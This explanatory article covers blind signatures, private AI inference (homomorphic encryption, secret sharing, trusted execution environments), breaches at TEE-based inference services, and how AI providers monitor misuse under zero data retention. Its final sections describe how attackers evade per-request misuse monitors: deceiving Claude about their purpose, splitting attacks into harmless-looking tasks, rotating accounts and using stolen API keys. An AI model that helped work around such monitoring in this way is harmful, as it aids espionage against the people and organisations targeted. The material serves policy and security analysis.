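The two games place no limit on the content of the messages. A requester who bought ten blind signatures and put them on ten fraudulent contracts would not win the counting game, because ten requests produced ten signatures. A signer that can't read what it signs therefore has to make sure that the content doesn't matter.

*Achieving Electronic Privacy* (Chaum, 1992) describes a bank that gives each key one fixed meaning, with one key for one-dollar notes, another for five-dollar notes, and so on. A signature made with the one-dollar key means that the bank will pay one dollar to the first person who deposits the note. If Alice uses the sentence "The bank owes Alice a million dollars" as her serial number, she pays a dollar for the signature and the bank will pay a dollar for the note. The blinding attack gains nothing here, because there is no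 message that the bank would need to refuse to sign with the one-dollar key.

This works only if everyone who relies on the signature knows what the key means and the bank uses the key for nothing else. If the bank also signed loan agreements with its one-dollar key, Alice's sentence could cost it much more than a dollar.

The bank also counts the signatures it gives by charging an account for each one. Because of one-more unforgeability, this count limits how much the bank can owe. After a thousand one-dollar withdrawals, at most a thousand valid coins can exist, even if all the customers conspire.

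A coin is only a number, so customers can still copy it. The bank therefore records spent coins and accepts each serial number only once. The list of spent coins would otherwise grow forever, so Chaum suggests building expiry dates into the note numbers, which would let the bank delete old entries.

Many websites now rely on the same arrangement. Green describes Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare, Apple, Google and others use to let people show they have passed a check, such as a test that they are human, without identifying themselves. The user gets a blind signature on a random serial number and later presents the signed number to a website, which checks it against a database of used numbers. Each token shows only that it was issued to someone entitled to one. Someone who steals fifty tokens can pass only fifty checks.

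### Giving the signer back some control

A key with one fixed meaning can be too restrictive. A company may want its tokens to expire, an election office may want to be sure it is signing a ballot, and the police may want to trace a payment. Cryptographers have found several ways to let a signer see or check part of what it signs, which reduce the requester's privacy to different degrees.

In a partially blind signature, the signer can read some metadata that both sides have agreed on, such as an expiry date, but not the rest of the message. Alimi, Pope and Pornin (2023), in *Security Review of RSA Blind Signatures with Public Metadata*, examined an RSA version for Google. This version derives a separate public exponent from each piece of metadata, and the signer computes the matching private exponent. A signature made for one date therefore fails the check for any other date. The scheme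 extends Chaum's idea of one key per coin value to a potentially unlimited number of keys that all share one modulus. The reviewers found two minor faults, which the designers fixed. One was a length off by one bit, which would have made about half of all signing attempts fail.

Metadata narrows down who could have sent a token. If ten thousand people hold tokens that expire on the first of the month, any of them could have sent a given token with that date. If the metadata contains the exact second of purchase, it may identify the buyer despite the blinding. The formal definition therefore requires unlinkability only between requests with the same metadata.

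A signer can also check a random sample, a method called cut-and-choose. The requester submits many disguised messages, and the signer picks half of them for the requester to open. If those all follow the rules, the signer signs the others unread. Chaum and colleagues used cut-and-choose to let shops accept coins without contacting the bank each time. Their coins contain the customer's account number, split into many pairs of numbers. Either number of a pair looks random, but the two together reveal the account. When Alice pays, the shop picks at random which number of each pair she must show. Spending the coin once reveals nothing about her. If she spends it again elsewhere, the second shop will almost certainly ask for the other number of at least one pair, and the bank can then work out her account number.

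The bank opens a sample to check that the pairs contain Alice's account number. Suppose she submits 40 candidates and the bank opens 20. To get a completely untraceable coin, she would have to fake exactly the 20 that stay closed, and her chance of guessing them is one in 138 billion. If she fakes only ten, the bank will miss all of them about once in 4,600 attempts. Even then, if she spent the coin twice, its ten honest pairs would have a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of exposing her.

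Opening the sample doesn't reduce Alice's privacy, because she never uses the opened candidates and they share no random numbers with the closed ones. But this works only because one serial number is as good as another. Someone with a particular message to hide, such as a vote, can't open half of the copies without revealing it. Chaum and colleagues also describe an extension that lets the bank cancel all of a cheat's coins after one double spend. It requires a hidden link between each customer's coins, so privacy then depends on a computation being too hard to carry out.

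In the 1990s cryptographers proposed "fair" blind signatures, which let a trustee, such as a court, link a signature to the session in which the signer made it. Some versions let the bank recognize a coin from a suspicious withdrawal when someone deposits it, while others trace a suspicious coin back to its withdrawal. The trustee's power to trace reduces everyone's privacy, including that of people nobody suspects. Alice is anonymous only as long as the trustee stays honest and keeps its keys safe, and a stolen key could expose years of past payments.

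The requester can instead prove that the hidden message satisfies a rule. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. An election office could refuse to sign a blinded message without proof that it is a vote for one of six listed candidates, and it would not learn which one. Cryptographers call this a predicate blind signature. The requester doesn't have to open any messages, and a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing. How much the signer learns depends on the rule, since a signer who demanded proof that the vote was for candidate three would learn the whole vote. The rule also has to be precise enough for a computer to check.

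Green explains how similar proofs let a website ban a user after the signing without learning who the user is. Each user holds a credential containing a secret key that the issuer signed without seeing. On every visit, the site sends a new label, and the user replies with a code computed from the label and the key, along with a proof that the code is correct. To ban a visitor, the site adds the label and code from that visit to a list. From then on, every visitor must prove that their key did not produce any code on the list. The work grows with the list, because each ban adds one more statement for everyone to prove.

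### The perfect crime

von Solms and Naccache (1992), in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*, objected that blind signatures would also protect kidnappers. They take their example from a book of criminal cases. In Tokyo in the early 1970s, a man opened a bank account under a false name, kidnapped the baby of a television actor and demanded 5 million yen, payable into the account. The police had the bank's central computer report withdrawals as they happened and placed officers near the cash machines. They caught the man a few days later when he tried to use his card.

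Von Solms and Naccache argue that with blind cash, the kidnapper would not have needed the account to collect his money. He could have made up a set of serial numbers, blinded them and posted the results to the authorities, with instructions to have them signed and to publish the signatures in a newspaper. He could then have divided out the blinding factors to get valid coins. The police would have a copy of every number the bank had signed for him, but the coins he spent would carry different numbers.

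Chaum had already considered extortion in *Security Without Identification*, which points out that people who withdraw notes know the serial numbers and can report them. The bank can then refuse the notes or identify whoever deposits them. This would deter a blackmailer who takes the notes from a victim's wallet. In a mailing-list post, Burdges (2016) makes the same argument for GNU Taler, a modern payment system based on blind signatures, and adds that an extortionist would need to control the withdrawal itself. The kidnapper in the newspaper story does this by choosing the serial numbers and blinding factors himself, so the family has no serial numbers to report.

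GNU Taler also lets the authorities see what merchants receive, while customers stay anonymous (Dold, 2019, *The GNU Taler System*). A kidnapper who collected his ransom the way a shop collects payments would be easy to find. But if he gets the victim or the bank to withdraw coins directly into his own wallet, the system treats him as a customer and keeps him anonymous. Taler's developers call this the withdraw loophole.

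Fair blind signatures were partly an answer to ransom demands, since a trustee could help the bank recognize the kidnapper's coins. But a kidnapper who can dictate what the bank signs can also demand that it leave the trustee out. Any check during signing has this weakness, because the bank is acting under threat. Once the child is safe, the bank could cancel the signing key and invite customers to exchange their unspent coins. They would reveal the serial numbers and blinding factors, and the bank would match these to its records of ordinary withdrawals and issue new blind coins in return. Customers would not expose any purchases, because these coins are unspent. The kidnapper's coins would match only the numbers he had posted. But the exchange would not recover anything he had already spent.

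The objection therefore holds against Chaum's basic scheme, and the replies make the crime riskier without ruling it out. But the bank knows exactly how many coins it signed for the kidnapper, and he can't make any more. Von Solms and Naccache themselves call the crime perfect only in its financial aspect, since the police can still investigate the kidnapping. They wanted to keep blind signatures, which they thought could benefit people in general, and they wanted researchers to develop formal methods for finding such conflicts in new security mechanisms.

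### Hiding who asks and hiding what is asked

Blind cash keeps Alice's identity from Bob but doesn't hide what she is buying, because Bob has to know what to hand over. Likewise, an online service that accepts blind-signed tokens can read a request without learning who sent it.

*A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Liao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposes selling access to AI models in this way. A customer logs in, pays for a number of requests and creates a random ticket for each. The provider signs the blinded tickets with a partially blind signature, whose metadata includes the model type and maximum request length. The customer then logs out, and later sends each request with one unblinded ticket. The provider checks that the signature is valid and the ticket is unused, then passes the request in plain text to the model, which needs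 no changes.

A subscriber starts with a single ticket and includes a new blinded one with every request. The provider signs the new ticket and returns it with the answer. Liao and colleagues say the provider doesn't need to keep a list of used tickets, because a subscription allows unlimited requests until it expires. But without a list, subscribers can copy a ticket and share it with any number of people, so a provider that wants to prevent sharing has to keep one.

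Much of the proposal is about keeping metadata from identifying people. If each subscription ran for a month from purchase, its end date could reveal who the customer is. Liao and colleagues therefore have all monthly subscriptions end on the first of the month. They also replace billing by the amount of text with standard plans, in which every request has the same maximum length. Customers lose some flexibility on price and dates but can hide among everyone who bought the same plan.

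Blind signatures can't hide other clues to a customer's identity. An internet address may identify the customer, so Liao and colleagues suggest connecting through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Timing can also identify people. Green warns that if the same company issues and accepts Privacy Pass tokens, it can compare when it signed one with when one came back. The request itself may contain a name, an employer or a distinctive writing style. Liao and colleagues exclude this from their guarantee, which covers only what the provider could learn beyond the text of the requests.

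A provider that sold access this way could still run classifiers on every request and refuse the harmful ones, because it would have the full text. But it couldn't ban the person sending them, because it would no longer have the account that normally links one person's requests. With private inference, by contrast, the provider knows which account sent a request but can't read it.

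## AI services that compute on text the provider cannot read

The signer in the blinding attack signed a message it could not read. Private inference applies the same idea to an AI model. The user sends a prompt in a form the provider cannot read, the provider runs the model on it, and only the user can read the answer.

An RSA signer only has to raise a number to a power, and the algebra of that operation makes the input easy to hide. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and performs billions of multiplications, additions and comparisons for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Engineers have tried two ways of hiding the text during this computation. One keeps the numbers hidden throughout, by encrypting them or splitting them between servers. The other decrypts the text on the provider's premises, inside a part of the machine designed to keep the provider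 from looking in. The first gives the stronger guarantee, but the private AI services now open to the public use the second because it is much faster.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Textbook RSA can do this for multiplication. With the toy key from earlier sections (n = 3233, e = 17, d = 2753), a user encrypts 5 as 3086 and 13 as 47. A server that receives only those two numbers multiplies them to get 145,042, which reduces to 2790 mod n. The user raises 2790 to the power d mod n and gets 65, which is 5 × 13.

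Textbook RSA is no use for private inference. It turns 5 into 3086 every time, so the server could encrypt likely inputs with the public key and look for a match. It also can't add encrypted numbers, and a language model needs both addition and multiplication. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allows any amount of both. A simpler, related scheme, which he published with three colleagues in 2010, encrypts single bits and is easy to try by hand.

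The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the user adds a small random even number to it, and then a random multiple of 101. Here are two encryptions of the bit 1:

1 + 6 + 707 = 714

1 + 4 + 404 = 409

To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. If the server adds the two encrypted numbers, it gets 1123, which leaves a remainder of 12, so the answer is 0. That is correct because 1 + 1 is 0 in binary when you ignore the carry. If the server multiplies them, it gets 292,026, which leaves 35, so the answer is 1. With these two operations on bits, a server can do any calculation a computer can.

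The small even numbers, known as noise, protect the key. Without them, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of 101, and anyone could find the key as a common divisor. But noise grows with each operation. The remainders 7 and 5 became 35 after one multiplication. If the server multiplies by 409 again, the remainder should be 175. Because that is more than 101, the user gets 74 instead and reads 0, when the right answer is 1. Real schemes use enormous numbers to leave room for the noise. When that room runs low, the server can reduce the noise in an encrypted number by running the decryption procedure on it in encrypted form, but this is slow.

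With homomorphic encryption, the readable text never leaves the user's device, which also holds the only key. The provider can store the encrypted prompt indefinitely, but neither the provider nor anyone who steals the prompt can read it.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design report by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concludes that homomorphic encryption is not yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed they need. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues similarly call the computational overhead prohibitive for large cloud models. They also object that these methods need access to the model's parameters, which a company selling a secret model won't want to give.

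### Splitting a prompt between two servers

Another way to keep the numbers hidden is to split each one into two shares and send them to different servers. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 1000, so only the last three digits count. To hide 65, the user picks a random number, 412, for server A and sends 653 to server B. The two shares add up to 1065, which leaves 65. Server A learns nothing from 412, since it could have received that number whatever the user was hiding. The same is true of server B and 653.

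Now suppose the model has to compute 3 times the first input plus 2 times the second, and the inputs are 65 and 20. Each server does the sum on its own shares:

| | First input | Second input | 3 × first + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's shares | 412 | 907 | 50 |
| Server B's shares | 653 | 113 | 185 |
| True values | 65 | 20 | 235 |

The user adds 50 and 185 and gets 235. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of weighted sums like this one, and the servers can compute them without communicating with each other.

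Comparisons are harder because neither server can tell the size of a number from its share, and a model often treats a number differently depending on its size, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses a technique called function secret sharing. Before the user sends anything, each server receives a key and a share of a random mask, say 700. When the servers reach a hidden number, say 65, they add their shares of the mask to their shares of the number and reveal the total, 765, to each other. They learn nothing about the hidden number from the total because neither knows the mask. To check whether the hidden number is below 100, they now need to check whether the total is between 700 and 799. Each server applies its key to 765 and gets a share of the answer without learning the range.

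With a mask of 950, the range would run past 1000 and start again at 0. This must stay hidden from the servers because it would reveal something about the mask. Each number also needs a fresh mask, because if two numbers had the same one, subtracting one total from the other would reveal the difference between the numbers. Blinding factors have to be fresh for the same reason.

Until recently, engineers designed a separate protocol for each operation of this kind, which was slow and error-prone. FuseFSS generates them all from short descriptions. Ma and colleagues found that it ran BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the fastest earlier system built on function secret sharing, with the same accuracy. The servers exchanged 9 to 16% less data during a request. The keys took 14 to 23% less time to generate and were 20 to 24% smaller. These savings apply to every request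 because the servers can use each key only once.

These gains are useful, but private inference of this kind is still far from everyday use with the best models. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, far more than BERT. Every comparison also still requires the two servers to exchange data, which a single server would not have to do.

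As with homomorphic encryption, only the user's device holds the readable text, but the two servers together hold everything needed to reconstruct it. Ma and colleagues assume that at most one server is corrupt, that it still follows the protocol, and that a trusted process hands out the masks and keys. If one AI company ran both servers, its staff could add the shares together and read the prompt for as long as the shares existed. The company would need an independent partner willing to pay for the second set of machines.

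### Inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, designed so that the machine's operator can't read its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties it needs. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't reach the TEE's memory. Debugging tools, which could otherwise watch or alter the program, don't work inside it. The hardware can produce signed evidence of which code is running there, a process called remote attestation.

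The evidence is there to keep providers from lying about which program they run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can be combined, points out that organizations sometimes claim to run one program while running another. A provider could completely block its own staff from accessing a machine and still install a program on it that copies every prompt to a database. Users therefore need to know what program the machine is running as well as that nobody can see inside it.

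A request to such a service typically goes like this:

1. When the protected machine starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software as it loads. The code inside then creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The user's app asks for evidence. The hardware signs a document that contains the hash and the public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
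3. The app checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the provider has published. If either check fails, it doesn't send the prompt.
4. The app uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, and sends the prompt through it. The provider's ordinary servers pass the data along but can't read it.
5. The code inside the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model on it and encrypts the reply.
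6. The app decrypts the reply, and the code inside the TEE deletes the text, if that is what its developers wrote it to do.

In step 5 the prompt is ordinary readable text. The model works on unencrypted numbers, which is why a TEE is so much faster than homomorphic encryption. Code in the TEE can read the prompt even though the operator can't, so a developer can run safety checks there. That code could also save the prompt to a disk or send it to someone else, and the hardware would not prevent it.

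The software therefore determines how long the readable text survives. The text normally exists in the TEE while the model works on the request. To be sure that nothing keeps it longer, a user or an independent auditor has to read the source code and confirm that it matches the hash in the evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this check as optional. Without it, they note, the user has to trust the model's owner as well as the company that runs the machines.

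Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which are separate from the machine's main processor, so the text has to reach them without becoming readable on the way. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE. In the most secure arrangement, only the accelerator has the key, and the rest of the server forwards data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the accelerator, so the text is readable in two places. If the accelerator has no protection of its own, engineers can attach it to the main processor's TEE.

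### How Anthropic would build it

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* accompanies the report with Pattern Labs and describes a design the company was working on for Claude. Anthropic presents it as early research and doesn't promise a product. The design is meant to protect users' data and the model's weights, which a well-resourced thief might try to steal.

The prompt arrives at Anthropic encrypted. An API server, which handles incoming requests, decrypts it, turns it into tokens, encrypts it again and passes it to an inference server. Most of the software on the inference server is "untrusted", meaning that it only handles encrypted data and engineers can change it often without risking confidentiality. This software forwards the request to the loader, a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the prompt, sends it to the accelerator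 and encrypts the result before returning it.

The loader gets its decryption keys from a keyserver, which releases them only after checking the attestation evidence. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. Keeping the trusted part small leaves less code in which a mistake could expose the text.

But the prompt is readable at two points in this design, and Anthropic mainly discusses the second. It considers the security of the first, the API server, equally important but leaves that for another occasion. If the API server were an ordinary machine, an employee or intruder who controlled it could read every prompt before it reached the loader.

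Whoever runs the keyserver decides which code is trustworthy, so as long as Anthropic runs it, users have to rely on Anthropic's judgment. The company says it is exploring designs in which outside parties check the code and run their own keyservers. For the time being, it would also depend on its cloud suppliers to keep the buildings and the underlying software secure, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory between main processors and accelerators was not yet well established.

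### Masking what the GPU sees

Huang and colleagues propose Talaria, a system that combines a TEE with a technique much like blinding. The provider's GPU does the heavy multiplication on disguised numbers, while the TEE does everything that requires readable text. Talaria disguises the numbers by addition, whereas the RSA requester uses multiplication.

Suppose the TEE holds 65 and needs to multiply it by a weight of 3, which is stored only on the GPU. The TEE adds a mask of 412 and sends 477. The GPU returns 477 × 3 = 1431. The TEE subtracts 412 × 3 = 1236 to get 195, which is 65 × 3.

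The TEE has to get the correction, 1236, without learning the weight. RSA blinding doesn't have this problem because the signature on r^e is r, which the requester already knows. In Talaria, the TEE first sends the GPU a base number, say 4, which needn't be secret, and the GPU returns 4 × 3 = 12. The TEE then picks a new secret multiplier for each token. If the multiplier is 103, the mask is 4 × 103 = 412 and the correction is 12 × 103 = 1236.

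If the system used single numbers, the TEE could divide 12 by 4 to get the weight, which Talaria is also supposed to keep secret. The real system uses large tables of numbers, and its base has too few rows for the TEE to work out the weights.

Having so few rows also weakens the masks. For example, if the hidden numbers are 65 and 20, the base is 1 and 2, and the secret multiplier is 412, then the masks are 412 and 824, and the GPU receives 477 and 844. Anyone who knows the base can double the first number and subtract the second to get 110, which equals 2 × 65 − 20 because the masks cancel. Huang and colleagues' proof treats the masks as indistinguishable from uniformly random numbers, but masks built this way can be distinguished from them.

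In experiments, the best available attacks recovered only 1.34% of tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% when the GPU received the numbers undisguised. An attack designed to exploit these leftover combinations might recover more. The answers were identical to the original model's because the masks cancel exactly.

### Services that work this way

Apple was the first large company to offer private inference to the public. Since 2024 it has sent Apple Intelligence tasks that are too demanding for a phone or laptop to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users get AI help such as message summaries. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own AI chips. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging service Signal, also uses TEEs.

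Several smaller companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, make private inference a main selling point. They mostly serve open models, whose weights anyone can download. Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, runs on NEAR AI's service.

OpenAI has not yet launched such a service. In late 2025, while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million chats in a copyright case, it said its long-term plans included encrypting users' messages so that OpenAI couldn't read them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

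Outsiders can check some of these systems more easily than others. They can match the published code to the hash in the attestation evidence only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same program. At the end of 2025, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, and Google had published only a summary of an audit, with no source code. The security firm Trail of Bits, which reviewed Meta's system, rated its lack of fully reproducible builds a serious problem because changing a single instruction could create a backdoor.

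### Attacks on the hardware and on attestation

A TEE moves the user's trust from the provider to the chip maker, and the chips have a mixed security record. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on the main TEE technologies of Intel and AMD. An attacker who controls the server and places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory can replay old encrypted data to the processor. Researchers had already broken Intel, AMD and Nvidia protections in 2025 with interposers that cost less than $1,000.

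Attacks like these need someone in the data center, and AMD and Nvidia exclude many of them from what they promise to prevent. This exclusion is serious for private inference, because the provider or its cloud supplier is already in the data center. A TEE offers good protection against a curious employee with a password, but much less against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines to read prompts.

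Apple tries to make physical attacks less rewarding. It has circuit boards X-rayed during manufacture to check for tampering. It also routes requests through outside companies that hide who sent them, so an attacker who has compromised one machine can't steer a particular person's prompts to it.

Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not which machine the user is connected to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could use this weakness to divert a connection, so that the user's app checks evidence from a genuine TEE and then encrypts the data for a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system for WhatsApp is among those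 affected.

### Phala and NEAR AI in November 2026

Intruders got into two private inference services in the autumn of 2026, and in neither case did they have to defeat the hardware.

The first came to light through a test of ordinary AI providers. The security company Dragos planted fake passwords and unique web links in about two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from inside three providers for months without the providers noticing. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then removed three providers from its platform. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name them, but Miller says one was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in TEEs.

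Miller argues that the TEE, used properly, should have stopped this theft. But the server the attackers reached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. They also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE's protection. Steve Phillips, an outside developer, had previously reported that Phala was handling customers' requests with software left in a development mode.

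Earlier in the year, in June, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) had also disclosed a flaw in its cloud service, part of the software around its TEEs, that let someone make unauthorized changes to customers' protected machines. The attacker added a script that may have read secret settings after the machines started up and decrypted them.

The Dragos test provides too little evidence to show whether TEE services are more or less safe than others. There was only one case among the three providers, which Miller estimates together handled at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. As a result of the test, Phala lost its main source of business. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent nothing after 11 November.

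The second break-in was at NEAR AI, through a flaw in software inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces it to SGLang, an open-source program the company uses to run its models. The flaw let an intruder run code on one of the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

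According to Miller, the break-in depended on two mistakes. NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, though operators are supposed to. The company relied on another program to keep outsiders away from those functions, and that program had a bug that let a request through.

The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside any TEE. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its passwords and keys. The company says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE.

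Attestation could not have warned NEAR AI's users about the flaw, because the flaw was in the code that the evidence correctly identified as running. Allen and colleagues similarly note in their survey that trusted computers offer their guarantees only for a correctly constructed program. Phala had the protection but was not using it. Neither break-in suggests that the chips failed.

Publishing the code gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws first, and at NEAR AI one company nearly did. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every version of the software since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only one program kept outsiders from reaching them. But it missed the bug in that program and didn't notice that one of the functions could run an intruder's code.

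Other outside reviews have missed serious problems too. In November a researcher who goes by KTibow reported a flaw in Venice's encryption. Venice resells other companies' private inference, and its own server supplies the key that the TEE uses to encrypt each answer. A dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into that server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had not found the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit for this group of systems, a 2025 audit of dstack, the software that Phala and NEAR AI both build on.

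## Requests a provider can read but may still miss

Unlike the services in the previous section, most AI services let the provider read requests, but providers still miss some misuse. A provider may have deleted the earlier requests that would explain the latest one. It may have every request and find only ordinary work. Or the text may be in a form that the model can interpret but the software checking it cannot.

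### What a check on one request can miss

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still check each request, but it can't take account of what the same customer asked yesterday.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many people who work in security might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

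A customer's history can be much stronger evidence than a single conversation. Suppose one customer in a thousand is an attacker, and in each conversation an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the customer is an attacker is still only about 1 in 500, so banning everyone who asked it would ban about 500 innocent customers for every attacker. After ten conversations that each contain such a question, the chance is slightly better than even. Real evidence would build up more slowly, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other for innocent reasons too.

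A running score of this kind, like Microsoft's count of alarms, needs no stored text, but the provider has to know in advance which questions to count. Stored text lets investigators search later for something nobody was counting at the time. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The company found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm as well as benefit.

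Scoring each account separately fails when one user has many accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days and saved some of the exchanges to train its models. It spread the requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The largest campaign of this kind that Anthropic has measured came from Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

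Anthropic finds such networks partly from metadata and irregular patterns of activity, so ZDR would not hide them completely. But metadata helps less when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

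### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. They are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also announced that it would keep all prompts and outputs from both models for at least 30 days, including those sent through cloud companies that offer Claude. As Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned, this rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, and they could not opt out. Customers could still use older models with zero retention. Nothing changed for consumer plans, where Anthropic already stored conversations.

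Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect espionage and extortion campaigns. It also cited the models' greater capabilities and people who try repeatedly to get past a safeguard, since a system with no memory may treat each attempt as an isolated one. According to Forrester, the company also wanted to discover new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

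Many businesses found this hard to accept. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that privacy rules kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a careful review by an Anthropic employee could be a problem.

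According to Anthropic, these customers generally understood why comparing requests was useful. Their objections were mostly about who would store and read the text, which left room for a compromise.

In August Anthropic was still defending the rule in a risk report quoted by Axios. The company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. The following week OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect such attacks while preserving ZDR. A day later Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the company had been working on something similar with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack.

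Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system reached public beta in late November.

Willing's headline overstates the policy. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day minimum remains the default and also applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added to the list on 9 November. The temporary ZDR option covers the Fable models but not Mythos. It is mainly for customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic, whether or not the company stores the text afterwards.

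For customers who took the option, Anthropic gave up comparing requests with one another, which it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Limiting the option to selected organizations makes it less likely that the customer is an attacker, but it doesn't help if someone steals the customer's key. Anthropic lists stolen business credentials as a form of misuse that is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Nobody can count the missed misuse later, because the text is gone.

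### Ordinary work with a hidden purpose

A provider that keeps the text of requests may still not recognize what they are for. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* explains that the attackers lied about who they were and what they were doing, and divided the attack into separate tasks. Claude was therefore working on parts of an attack without being told their overall purpose.

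Anthropic later compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and every observation fitted a category. The highest-risk actors stood out because they had AI agents link the techniques together and decide what to do next, which the catalogue does not yet cover. A monitor that looks for known techniques one request at a time could recognize each of them and still underestimate the operation.

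The September 2026 report describes an espionage operation against roughly 50 organizations in fields including education, energy, finance and government. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

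The operators ran several teams of AI agents at once. One team looked for flaws in security products while others tried to break into networks, developed malware or collected public military documents. A lead agent would split a job among many subagents. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue from where an earlier one had stopped.

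Pogorelec cites this operation to show why checking single requests is not enough. It is good evidence that one campaign can be spread over many sessions, but weaker evidence that its parts looked harmless, because writing exploits for security products and sorting stolen passwords ought to attract attention on their own.

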